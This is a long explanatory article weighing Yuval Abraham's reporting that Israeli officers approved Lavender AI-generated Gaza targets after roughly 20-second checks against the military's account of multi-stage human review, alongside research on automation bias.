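# Yuval Abraham's claim that human review of AI-generated targets in Gaza was a "rubber stamp"

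## What Abraham reported about human review of AI-generated targets

Yuval Abraham is an Israeli journalist and filmmaker. Since 2019 he has written for +972 Magazine, an English-language site with Israeli and Palestinian staff, and for its Hebrew partner, Local Call. He co-directed *No Other Land*, which won the Academy Award for best documentary in 2025. Since October 2023 he has reported mainly on how the Israeli military chooses whom and what to bomb in Gaza.

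In *Lavender*, published on 3 April 2024, Abraham reported that intelligence officers had approved people for bombing based on an AI system's ratings, after checks of about 20 seconds. He also reported that one officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp". The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this and say an analyst independently examines every target.

Lavender is a decision-support system, which is software that gives a person information or recommendations for a decision that the person formally makes. Another example is a hospital program that flags suspicious X-rays for a radiologist. Abraham and the military agree that an officer is involved after Lavender produces its output and before a bomb is dropped. *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, therefore places the dispute in what happens after "the machine has had a first look".

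Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a radiologist may be showing this bias if they order a biopsy because a program flagged a harmless shadow, despite contrary evidence in the patient's file. Meaningful human control is a standard from the debate over autonomous weapons. It requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to decide on it and be accountable for it.

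Abraham's figure of 20 seconds is for target review, in which an intelligence officer checks that the system has correctly marked a person or place. Strike approval is a separate, later decision, in which a commander decides whether to attack that target at a given time, with a given weapon and a given number of expected civilian deaths.

### How Lavender and the Gospel work

According to the officers whom Abraham interviewed, the military gave Lavender data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group, and the system learned which characteristics they shared. It then looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. As examples of such characteristics, Abraham listed sharing a WhatsApp group with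 a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. He took these from a 2021 book on "target machines" by a man he identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book does not name Lavender, so the examples illustrate the method but may not match the characteristics the system used.

Someone has to set the score above which a person becomes a potential target. In a 2023 lecture on a system of this kind, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre said that his staff rank the results and set this threshold, and he stressed that people make the decisions in the end. B., a senior officer who used Lavender during the war, told Abraham that the threshold changed, and that officers attacked at a lower one on days when they ran out of targets. B. said the system produced 37,000 potential human targets "at its peak", but that the number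 changed all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative. Human judgement therefore entered the process when someone chose the threshold, and that choice could add a great many potential targets.

The Gospel suggests buildings and other structures as targets. Human Rights Watch (2024), which assessed four digital tools that the military has used in Gaza, also distinguishes the Gospel, which lists structures, from Lavender, which rates people. A reviewer checking a building has to establish what militants do there, while a reviewer checking a person would have to read records of calls, phones and contacts to determine whether he belongs to an armed group. A third program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when they came home.

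### The claim in its strongest form

Abraham's six sources were intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. They said that in earlier wars the military reserved the term "human target" for senior operatives. To add a target, an officer cross-checked the evidence of the man's rank, found his address and contact details, and established when he was at home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to the sources, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his importance. Officers could not research tens of thousands of people by hand in this way, and B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

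The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, and found the system 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. It did not require them to find out why the system had marked someone or to examine the underlying raw intelligence. The sources said the army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order.

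For suspected junior militants, the officer's only remaining check was that the target was male. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. said that hearing a voice was enough to tell. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage", he told Abraham, and he reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

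The 90 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. A sample of this kind measures how many of the marked people belong on the list at the threshold in force when staff drew it. If officers later lowered the threshold, they let in people who resembled known militants less closely, and the sample no longer measured the list's accuracy. B. recalled that under a broader definition the system began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers. The figure also depends on what counts as "affiliation", since Hamas governed Gaza and employed many people who did not fight. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Chance error matters less, since with 400 names in the sample it would be about three percentage points either way.

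### What a check of sex can catch

At 20 seconds per name, reviewing all 37,000 names on the list at its reported peak would take about 206 hours, or under three eight-hour days for ten officers. Ten minutes per name would take almost 6,200 hours.

If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be listed by mistake. If 5 per cent of them were women, checking each person's sex would remove 185 and leave 3,515, lowering the list's error rate from 10 per cent to roughly 9.5.

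The 5 per cent is invented for illustration. The 37,000 was a peak, and the military did not strike everyone on the list, so 3,515 is not an estimate of people killed by mistake. Whatever the true figures are, this check can catch an error only when the person wrongly listed is a woman, and an officer who spent 20 minutes on it would catch no more errors than one who spent 20 seconds.

Checking only that a target was male would miss most of the errors that Abraham's sources described, because any man flagged by mistake would pass. The sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. B., one of the sources, thought that most mistakes arose when a target gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man.

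### Who said what

Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Near the top of the article, Abraham summarises one unnamed source, who said that human personnel often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target. Much further down, B. is quoted giving the same 20-second figure, but his phrase is "stamp of approval". The two passages very probably describe the same man, and the difference in wording may be a matter of translation. The figure is one officer's estimate of his own habit. He may have been typical, but Abraham attributes it to nobody else.

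The summary also omits a condition. It says the source spent 20 seconds "before authorizing a bombing", but in the full quotation B. says that once he had checked the man's sex there would be permission to bomb, "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The 20 seconds do not include that examination, which came between his check and the strike. The officers were critical of that step too. B. said that in the first week they attacked almost without considering collateral damage, and two sources said that the army then allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths, up to 15 or 20, for each junior militant.

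Other statements come from more people. Four sources gave the figure of 37,000. Abraham attributes the claims about the sample, the sweeping approval and the check of sex as the only supervision to "sources", without saying how many. In a later podcast, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he said that where he has only testimony he wants at least three sources for a point, and often four or five. If he kept to that rule here, the claim about the check of sex is considerably better supported than the claim about how long it took. He also said in the podcast that this check and the assessment of collateral damage were the only supervision for many months, which is a broader claim than the 2024 article's about the early stages of the war.

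Abraham's headline calls Lavender "the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree", and he writes of people who died because of "the AI program's decisions". The officers he quotes describe more human involvement: commanders who widened the definition of a target and set the permitted number of civilian deaths, and superiors who shouted for more targets. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. In retrospect, he considered this a serious decision that nobody at a high level had made.

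Readers can check little of this themselves. Abraham identifies the officers by an initial or as "a source", so readers often can't tell whether two unlabelled quotations come from different people. Fortune (2024), which covered the story a day later, could not verify it independently. +972's deputy editor explained in the podcast that Israeli law requires the magazine to submit articles with new information on security matters to the military censor, and forbids it to disclose what the censor removed. The censor may have removed details that would help settle the question of human review.

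B. also defended the system, which counts in favour of his testimony. He said of the statistical approach, "It has proven itself", and he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another officer defended the practice outright, arguing that verifying a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that in war one accepts the margin of error. Officers who think a shortcut is reasonable have less reason to exaggerate how little checking it involved.

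### The 2023 report, the interviews and the film

In November 2023, four months before his report on human review, Abraham published an investigation into the use of AI to target buildings. According to +972 Magazine's later summary, he drew on sources in military intelligence and the air force to report that Israel was using AI to generate bombing targets far faster than people could, creating what one source called a "mass assassination factory". Democracy Now!'s *Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), an interview with Abraham about the investigation, presents the use of AI as partly a response to earlier operations in Gaza in which the military had quickly run out of targets. The investigation focused on the volume of targets, and his April 2024 report examined how the same pressure for targets affected the officers who had to approve each name.

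When he returned to Democracy Now! in April 2024, Abraham drew the wider conclusion that "AI-based warfare allows people to escape accountability." The testimony supports this only in part. Officers who had to treat a rating as an order could plausibly say that the decision was not theirs. But according to the same testimony, people chose the threshold and approved the lists, and in principle they could be held accountable. Abraham also said in that interview that his sources were shocked by what they had taken part in, which fits some of the six better than it fits B.

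The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *NAZA*, an essay that accompanied the premiere, that over three years they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, at night on the rooftops of Tel Aviv. The filmmakers digitally altered the soldiers' faces and voices. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, quotes one officer who spoke of "mass killing on an industrial scale".

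These 24 witnesses may include some of the six from 2024, so the total is not necessarily 30. Abraham and Szor write that they had published some of the testimony almost immediately in their earlier reports, and the reviewer for Screen Daily (2026) found that most of the revelations had already appeared in print. One man in the film thinks it is better to leave identifying targets to AI than to "someone whose friend was killed by Hamas". He may well be B., who made a very similar remark.

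The film's main addition on human review is a higher error rate. An officer admits that Lavender is wrong about 15 per cent of the time, according to the International Cinephile Society's *Venice 2026 review* (2026). Screen Daily, in an interview with the directors, reports that the film describes this rate as one the military considered acceptable. On a list of 37,000 people, it would mean 5,550 errors, compared with 3,700 at 10 per cent. A lower threshold or a stricter definition of a militant could explain the difference, but neither article gives a reason.

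The film also includes people from the technical side, among them a man who helped develop Lavender. He admits that he was "uncomfortable", then adds that someone else would have done it (The National, 2026). Gulf Times reported that an interviewee who said he had worked on the system told the filmmakers its parameters were so complex that it was hard to understand. If someone who worked on Lavender struggled to follow it, an officer with only a name and a rating had little hope of working out why the system had marked a man, and could have tested the result only by going back to the raw intelligence. In *Naza*, a review for Little White Lies, Sales Ross (2026) describes officers saying that AI programs eased the guilt of giving final orders. B. had said something similar in 2024, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

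Reviews of the film by The National, Screen Daily, the International Cinephile Society and Sales Ross mention neither the 20 seconds per target nor the check of the target's sex, so the 2024 article remains the main evidence on those two points. Abraham has since shifted his argument, telling Screen Daily that the issue is the killing of civilians "in a calculated way, with full knowledge", not mistakes. A more careful target review would not answer that charge, because it concerns civilians whose deaths the officers had already counted when they approved the strike. The military responded to the film on the earlier question of who decides, telling The Jerusalem Post that highly trained people, not AI, make its targeting decisions.

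## The Israeli military's account of who decides, and what the 20 seconds measured

The military has responded to Abraham's reporting several times since April 2024. Its main claim has remained that an intelligence analyst identifies each target and a commander decides whether to strike it, but its description of what Lavender does has changed.

### The military's statements from 2024 to 2026

The Israeli military first responded on the day Abraham published. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the response from the military's website on 3 April, and the IDF has since put online the full text it sent to The Guardian, which had also covered the story. The military denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or attempts to predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed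 operatives "eligible to attack". It said that under its directives, analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.

The IDF (2024) set out these rules at greater length on 18 June in a paper on its data technologies. It updated the online version on 19 October 2026, so some of the wording may be newer. According to the paper, a standard operating procedure binds every intelligence officer. A trained analyst must identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve it. A person's presence in Lavender is not enough to make him a target. The paper gives more detailed instructions for the Gospel, requiring the analyst to examine the basis of each suggestion in light of its sources. For Lavender, it gives only the general rule that an analyst must assess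 the available intelligence.

In December 2024 the New York Times reported that some units considered a man a confirmed militant "if he was simply listed on Lavender". The IDF (2025) replied in January that it was unaware of such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It also suggested that the officers who described them might not have known of "subsequent commander oversight" that could have stopped a strike. This denial was weaker than the one in April 2024, because the military allowed that some officers may have broken the rule.

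After the premiere of *NAZA*, the IDF said on 11 September 2026 that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes. It issued a more detailed rebuttal on 1 October. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) quotes the rebuttal's seven points. In two of them, the military said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike" and that Lavender is "a database that assists intelligence analysts". The other five concern civilian harm. For example, the military denied that it had ever approved a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians. *IDF rejects 'NAZA' claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* (The American Israelite, 2026) reports that the military acknowledged mistakes in complex operations and said it had reviewed hundreds of incidents.

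Whenever the military describes Lavender in these answers, it calls it a database or a tool for analysts and says that a name in it does not authorise a strike. But the military's denial about AI has narrowed. In April 2024 it denied having any AI system that identifies militants, and by October 2026 it denied that AI selects targets independently. A program that scores people and passes the high scores to an officer would contradict the earlier denial but fit the later one. The June 2024 paper, at least in its current wording, already allows Lavender a role in identification, since it describes Lavender as a tool that "complements existing processes for identifying terror operatives".

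The April denial was also hard to reconcile with the 2023 Unit 8200 lecture about ranking results and setting a threshold. Perhaps the military meant that ranking people is different from identifying them. Neither the April statement nor the June paper mentions scores. The October denial does not contradict Abraham's sources, who never claimed that the system worked without officers.

### The seven stages

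The fullest description of the process comes from an unnamed military official in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), an article published on 24 September. The official listed seven stages but did not say which ones recheck a person's identity, so the last column below is inferred from the tasks he described.

| Stage | What happens | Could it catch a man wrongly marked as a militant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence analysis | Analysts gather and cross-reference sources | Yes |
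| 2. Intelligence verification | A separate intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate the target | Yes |
| 3. Operational planning | Staff from outside intelligence choose the munition, timing and desired effect | Unlikely |
| 4. Legal review | Military legal advisers assess the plan, set conditions or send it back | If they question the evidence of identity |
| 5. Command decision | A commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage, then approves, restricts or rejects the strike | If the commander questions that evidence |
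| 6. Real-time assessment | Staff check new surveillance or intelligence and may change or cancel the strike | Sometimes, for instance if another man is carrying the phone |
| 7. Post-strike review | A separate unit assesses the outcome | Too late for him |

The official objected mainly that the film's interviewees had all served in stage one and had no access to the later stages. He said that an analyst might remember a high early estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead with that estimate, when planners could have since reduced it by narrowing the target, changing the weapon or the timing, or using newer evacuation data. Shapiro (2026) reported in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* that the military also complained that the film left out the planners, legal advisers and commanders.

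This is a serious objection to testimony about how many deaths a commander knowingly accepted, but a weaker one to testimony about target review, because intelligence staff do that work in the process the military describes. An analyst from stage one is a good witness to how long he spent on a name, but not to what the verifying officer did with it afterwards.

The official was also surprisingly sure of where the interviewees had worked, since two weeks earlier the military had said that nobody could verify whether they had served in the IDF at all. By 1 October it was claiming only that they "usually refer to" limited, initial stages. The Guardian, which put the film online on 7 December, disputes this and says that some interviewees took part in several stages, including final approval, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

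### Was the 20 seconds the whole check?

B.'s check was not the only one before a strike. Collateral damage still had to be examined, as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out in its criticism of the film. The remaining disagreement is whether anyone after B. asked if the man was a militant.

The military's rules require a separate officer to verify the analyst's work, but B.'s account doesn't mention such a person. If B. was doing an analyst's job, either the later verification didn't happen, or he didn't know about it or left it out. But B. may have been the verifying officer. In that case, his 20 seconds were the second check, and Lavender had replaced the analyst who should have made the first. B. was a senior officer and called himself a "stamp of approval", which fits a verifying officer slightly better, but Abraham doesn't say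 what post he held.

A target's identity could be checked again at the later stages. In its June 2024 paper, the military lists "distinction", the legal requirement to tell fighters from civilians, among the assessments made before an attack, so a legal adviser or commander could ask what showed that the man belonged to Hamas. But they would depend on the file from intelligence officers. If it contained little more than a rating and a note that the target was male, they would have to send it back to learn more.

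Choosing a weapon or a time would not expose the mistake either. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post, gives the example of a building with another structure on one side and open space on the other. AI can help planners attack from the open side and spare the neighbours. That would not protect a man inside the building if Lavender had confused him with a militant of the same name.

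Israeli officials have given several examples of the later stages at work, and they all concern civilians near a target:

- The air force sometimes redirected missiles already in flight when civilians appeared near the strike zone, The Jerusalem Post reported.
- A veteran fighter pilot, Col. A., said that assessments of civilian risk are part of every stage of planning, according to Eichner (2026), in *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim*.
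- Defence sources said that approval stages had disqualified hundreds of potential targets over proportionality, meaning that the expected civilian harm was too great for the military gain, according to Ynet's *IDF*.

If the accounts are accurate, these constraints count against the idea that a strike followed automatically from 20 seconds of work. But the accounts don't include a case in which a later check found that the targeted man was not a militant. Such cases may well exist, and the military could have good reasons to keep them secret.

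### How far the two accounts fit together

Christopher Elliott, the war crimes researcher who wrote the Opinio Juris post, argued in April 2024 that the accounts largely describe different things. In his view, the military explained what the tools were for and how targeting is supposed to work, while Abraham's sources described what officers did with the tools in the first weeks of the war. He called it "plausible" that software built to help analysts had become, under the pressure of the war, a way of validating targets.

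Elliott also noticed that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. The military did not explicitly deny it in its June 2024 paper, its January 2025 reply or its statement of 11 September 2026 either, and none of the seven points of 1 October concerns the length of a check. Analysts could follow a rule to examine each target independently and still do so very quickly, unless the rule also specifies what they have to look at.

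To show how rushed the process was, Elliott used the air force's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time. If each target went to one lawyer, and the lawyers did nothing else, they would have had about 17 minutes per target.

Elliott doubts that lawyers could keep up a diligent review at that pace. But 17 minutes is far longer than 20 seconds, and some of those targets were probably known Hamas sites that analysts had validated before the war. The first 100 hours are also weak evidence of how officers checked Lavender's names, because Abraham's sources said the army approved the use of its lists about two weeks into the war.

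Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, give an account closer to the military's. Elliott reports that they call the AI tools a very preliminary part of the process and say that recommendations then go to a "target room" with legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers. Mimran adds that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject proposals. If those intelligence officers reopened the evidence on each junior militant, Abraham's sources were wrong to say that a check of the target's sex was the only supervision of Lavender's choices. Elliott does not report how often the officers did this, or whether they continued to do it in the first weeks of the war.

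Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, attacked Elliott's post in its comments. He objected to basing an accusation of war crimes on unnamed sources and pointed out that not every strike needs a lawyer's review. He also insisted that identifying a target and estimating collateral damage are separate steps. If so, an accurate estimate of civilian harm cannot make up for a poor check of who the target is.

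*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia for the London defence think tank RUSI, is more sceptical of the military. Sylvia had earlier argued that the Gospel played a limited role, and writes that the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. He argues that even if Lavender only manages information, analysts need to understand how it links people and how reliable those links are. He thinks the large number of targets makes it less likely that people analysed each one thoroughly. He also suspects that legal advice may have been reduced to a yes or no on whether the predicted deaths were within accepted rates. In that case, the legal review would have assessed civilian harm but not whether the target had been correctly identified.

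Sylvia says targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders in Gaza. Some officers may have followed the written procedure while others approved names in seconds, and both groups could be describing their own experience accurately.

The dispute over civilian deaths may also be partly about wording. Abraham's sources described a number of civilian deaths permitted for each junior militant. The military official told i24NEWS that an interviewee had probably confused this with a threshold above which a higher commander must approve the strike. Both could be describing the same number, since a threshold for higher approval is also the most a lower-ranking commander may approve alone. The two sides would still disagree about whether that commander weighed each strike individually, as the military says its rules require.

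### How reliable the evidence is

The military's criticism of the testimony is partly justified. The military said the film gives no specific targets, dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, and cites no directives or records from the time, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). Without such details, outsiders can't compare a witness's memory with what happened. The Guardian says it checked the testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. This gives the testimony some support, but the newspaper also publishes the film online, and readers have to take its word for what the documents contain.

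The witnesses have an obvious reason to stay anonymous. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has called for their prosecution for security offences and criminal defamation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza documentary NAZA to stream free online from December 7*. A date and a place might be enough to identify an officer. This explains the gaps in their accounts, but the information is still missing.

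The military prepared its October rebuttal without a copy of the film. It said that the filmmakers had refused its request for one and had not put their allegations to it before release, so it relied on press reports, the filmmakers' statements and a representative who attended a public screening. It therefore had little chance to investigate particular claims. This matters less for the claims about target review, because Abraham had published the main ones more than two years earlier.

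Most of the military's own evidence consists of rules, which is its weakness. In the October rebuttal, the military repeatedly cites what "binding IDF directives" permit or prohibit. A directive is good evidence of what the command wanted, and it gives an officer a reason to comply, but it can't show that officers complied in October 2023, which Abraham's sources dispute. In the June 2024 paper, the military describes its standard operating procedure but does not reproduce it. i24NEWS noted in December 2026 that the military had yet to say how often officers overrode recommendations from AI tools. Sylvia concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

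The New York Times wrote that officers "often lacked the time or resources" for certain ways of estimating civilian casualties. In its January 2025 reply, the military conceded that this was true of some phases of the war, but argued that the law requires only what is feasible. Estimating civilian harm is one of the later safeguards that the military says Abraham's sources overlooked.

### What other newspapers found

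The New York Times article of December 2024 gives the best independent support for Abraham's account, but only for his report that officers could rely on the Lavender list. It doesn't confirm that a check took 20 seconds. According to the military's reply, the Times interviewed more than 100 people, and three officers said that some units took a listing on Lavender as confirmation. The military stressed how few they were, but the proportion means little without knowing how many of the others had worked with Lavender. The three officers are unnamed, so some of them may also have spoken to Abraham.

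The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* calls the Times article's narrative about civilian casualties the product of "dubious inferences". It disputes the conclusion that Israel deliberately accepted more civilian deaths. The three officers were reporting on the narrower matter of how units treated a listing.

The Washington Post also investigated the military's AI programme. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from its "big data processing" systems, according to the version in the NZ Herald. That is consistent with both Abraham's account and the military's, since a sign-off can take 20 seconds or an hour. The Washington Post also found that senior officers had debated whether the recommendations were getting enough scrutiny, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post. This is more revealing, because it suggests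 that concern about weak review reached people well above the analysts who handled the names. It is unknown whether any of The Washington Post's sources had also spoken to Abraham.

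## Whether the officers showed automation bias or followed a policy

If officers approved names in about 20 seconds, they may have come to trust Lavender so much that they stopped checking its results, which would be automation bias. Or their commanders may have allowed or ordered short checks to attack more targets, in which case the officers were following a policy. Scholars have drawn both conclusions from the same few interviews.

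### Reading the testimony as automation bias

Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues directly for automation bias as an explanation, describing it as an "impulsive deference" to a machine's calculation of what counts as a target. He argues that operators short of time increasingly defer to the machine's answer, and he calls the safeguard of having a person approve each decision a "convenient fallacy". But he also observes that when people did intervene in Gaza, they seem to have widened the definition of a target, a choice that trust in the machine doesn't explain.

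In April 2024, the political theorist Elke Schwarz wrote in *Gaza war* that Abraham's report suggested autonomous warfare "is no longer a future scenario", even though officers still approved the names. This makes sense if their approval no longer affected the outcome, but it doesn't explain why it no longer did. She and Neil Renic also wrote, in a passage quoted by Opinio Juris, that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome" of such targeting. If expansion was the point, somebody wanted it, which is closer to a policy than to automation bias.

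Researchers in Utrecht University's Realities of Algorithmic Warfare programme also commented that month. Jessica Dorsey warned that systems like Lavender increase the speed and scale of destruction. Marijn Hoijtink pointed to weaker human oversight and objected that nobody could verify the 90 per cent accuracy figure. Both described how little the officers checked, which could result from either automation bias or a policy.

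The best evidence for automation bias is that B. trusted the statistical method more than a grieving soldier's judgement. Noah Sylvia of RUSI thinks the hurried reviews probably came from automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue combined. An officer who is tired or under pressure may cut a check short even if they don't trust the machine.

### Reading it as a policy

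In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* collected responses to Lavender from specialists in law and technology. Several blamed people. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said that "human decisions" determined how the military used the systems. The technology journalist Brian Merchant argued that AI gives militaries a rationale for violence they already wanted. The article also gives a practical reason for short checks: an army that generates targets rapidly needs people to authorise them rapidly.

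The timing fits a policy better than it fits automation bias. Abraham reported that the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until it approved the system's lists about two weeks into the war. Automation bias can develop without approval, and it would probably have grown gradually as officers saw the system get things right. If their checks changed when the army approved the lists, the decision to approve them is the more likely cause.

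At least one senior officer saw human approval as an obstacle before the war. According to Abraham, the commander of Unit 8200 described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets in his 2021 book, and proposed a machine to remove it. The book is a general argument, not an order, so it shows only that the idea was already circulating.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further, arguing that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. That suggests quick approval was useful for appearances as well as speed. Although officers who reviewed names are poor witnesses to what Israel's leaders intended, they can speak reliably about the demand for speed. B. told Abraham that the short check "saved a lot of time".

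Commanders could have been biased too. Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, an international relations lecturer at King's College London, told +972 Magazine he was struck by the "degree of autonomy and reliability" that the armed forces gave the technology. A commander who knew about the 10 per cent error rate and accepted it was making a trade-off, however harsh. But if he lowered the threshold and still assumed that 90 per cent of the names were right, he trusted Lavender more than the sample justified. His officers would then have been following a policy that resulted partly from automation bias.

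### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. They consider the weak form a kind of negligence. The strong form is a kind of deference, because the person treats the system's judgement as more credible than their own.

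They illustrate weak and strong automation bias with one medical experiment each. In the experiment on weak bias, 120 final-year medical students used simulated prescribing software. In the simpler cases, wrong advice led to 65.8 per cent more errors of acting on bad information than students made without the software, partly because they looked up less information themselves. In the experiment on strong bias, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 per cent, they gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one.

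Nothing Abraham's sources said clearly fits the strong form of automation bias, in which an officer might, for example, see that a phone had changed hands and approve its new owner anyway. The sources knew that about one name in ten was wrong, but this gave them no particular reason to doubt any given man. When officers heard contrary evidence, such as a woman's voice, they concluded that Lavender had made a mistake.

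The weak form fits better, but only if officers could realistically have consulted the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count evidence as accessible if the operator's workload or the system's design makes it unreasonably difficult to reach. They apply this to Lavender in a footnote responding to Downey. They argue that, to the extent that officers had no time to verify names, the resulting deaths were examples of "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system and were not caused by automation bias.

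B. may have had time to look at some of the evidence, if reviewing names was most of his job. He said he reviewed dozens of names a day. Even 90 names at 20 seconds each would take only half an hour, and an eight-hour shift would allow more than five minutes for each. But other duties may have filled his day, and five minutes may not be enough to make sense of a man's calls and contacts.

Even if the army never required officers to open the raw intelligence, an officer with access and a few spare minutes could still have looked, so weak automation bias remains possible. An officer who lacked access, or whose superior was demanding more names, had little choice.

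The lack of a requirement also makes it harder to tell what officers thought of the machine. An officer who trusted Lavender completely and one who privately doubted it could both have checked that the target was male and approved him. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a similar finding from a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many did not consider software for predicting reoffending particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions.

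The military's account makes automation bias more plausible. If its rule on independent examination was in force, an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name was probably breaking it, perhaps because he trusted the machine. But if Abraham's sources are right about the approval, the officer was doing what the army had asked.

### What the experiments measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use AI advice in a simple military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants could then change their answer after receiving advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether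 they described its source as thoroughly tested.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include people who switched to the right answer, so they measure reliance on AI and not automation bias itself. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. An officer who has not seen the intelligence on a man is similar to the weakest participants, because he has little basis for his own judgement.

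In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | General public |
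|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second row is more useful, because nobody can follow wrong advice when the AI is right. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study can't show that military training caused it. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets took part, and they answered three years after the public did, when AI tools had become much more familiar.

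The experiments show that some people will abandon a correct identification because a machine disagrees, even when nobody has ordered them to. Automation bias could therefore have affected Israeli officers, but these percentages can't be applied to them because the participants had no quota and no superior demanding targets. The participants also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas an officer reviewing Lavender's list started with the machine's answer. The tasks differed too, since a person may be able to compare a wing with a diagram in 10 seconds but can't read a man's phone records in 20.

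In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. The experts had made their own assessment before seeing the advice, which Lavender's reviewers apparently did not do.

Cadets in the West Point study changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the source of the advice, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the young people in the public sample. This bears on the army's approval of Lavender, because officers who hear that a sample of its names was 90 per cent accurate are given a similar assurance, and trained soldiers may be more inclined than civilians to act on it.

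In a footnote citing The Washington Post, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that early reports of Lavender operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. But B. did not say he was limited to 20 seconds a name, only that he spent that long. If commanders did set the acceptable level of confidence, that also supports the policy explanation. In their conclusion, the three researchers write that if standard procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior ranks and not an operator's automation bias.

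### How an organisation can create the bias

A policy can also produce automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the bias to the user, the design of the system and the organisation.

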